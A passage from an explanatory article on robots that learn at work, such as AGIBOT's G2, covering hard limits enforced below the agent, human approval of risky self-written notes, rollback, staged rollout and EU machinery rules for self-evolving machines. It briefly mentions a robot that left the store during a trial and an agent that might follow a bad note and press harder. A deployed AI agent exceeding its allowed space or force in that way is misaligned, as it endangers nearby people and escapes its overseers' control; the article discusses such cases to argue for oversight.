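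Fixed limits enforced below the agent, as in HODAgent, would hold even if the agent followed a bad note and commanded the arm to press harder. A boundary at the door would also have stopped the robot that left the store during the trial. 紫牛新闻, in a mostly enthusiastic report on Genie Master, says the industry still has to work on safe trial and error.

People wouldn't have to approve every note. Simate lets its agents continue with low-risk experiments and refers risky decisions to researchers, and a shop robot could work in a similar way. A note that adds a close-up could take effect the next morning, while one that changes the force, the speed or where the robot drives would wait for approval. This would weaken the claim of "no human in the loop", but a few minutes of review a day seems worthwhile.

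Rollback also requires more than restoring a saved copy. If AGIBOT discovered after two weeks that the hanging check was faulty, it would have to find every note and training example that had relied on that check. Otherwise, the next round of training could bring the mistake back.

Releasing a new method to a few robots first reduces the damage while the company looks for such faults. If the method drops nothing in 300 attempts, its true drop rate is probably below 1%. Ten robots that each hang 50 items a day could complete that test within a day. If AGIBOT instead installed the method on 1,000 such robots at once, and it dropped one item in 100, they would drop 500 items a day.

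### Rules for machines that change after sale

The European Union's new product safety law for machinery, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, covers machines of this kind. It replaces the older Machinery Directive and starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly. Machines placed on the EU market under the directive before that date may stay on sale, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. The regulation does not apply in the Shanghai store, which is under Chinese law, but it would cover a G2 sold in Europe.

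The regulation requires manufacturers to consider learning before they sell a machine. The risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", as quoted by IBF Solutions. AGIBOT advertises that its robots change at work, so it could hardly call such changes unforeseeable. It would have to consider what a bad note could make the arm do near a customer. The regulation also requires the control system to keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space.

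The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour technically, so it's unclear whether notes count. Policy RSI is the clearer case, because the machine's own experience changes its model. But Harness RSI also changes what the robot does, and "behaviour or logic" seems broad enough to include it.

A robot with self-evolving behaviour doesn't always have to be assessed by an outside body. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery for which this is compulsory, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Nemko, another testing company, describes a related category for machines with such AI systems built in for safety functions. A learning system that decides when to stop for a customer's hand probably falls into one of these two categories, but a policy that only hangs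 sweets probably doesn't. This gives AGIBOT a legal reason, as well as a technical one, to keep safety limits separate from anything that learns.

More detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery have to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* takes machinery out of most of the EU's AI Act and obliges the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's requirements include human oversight, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. If part of a G2 counted as high-risk, somebody would have to be able to supervise and stop it, even if nobody had to teach it.
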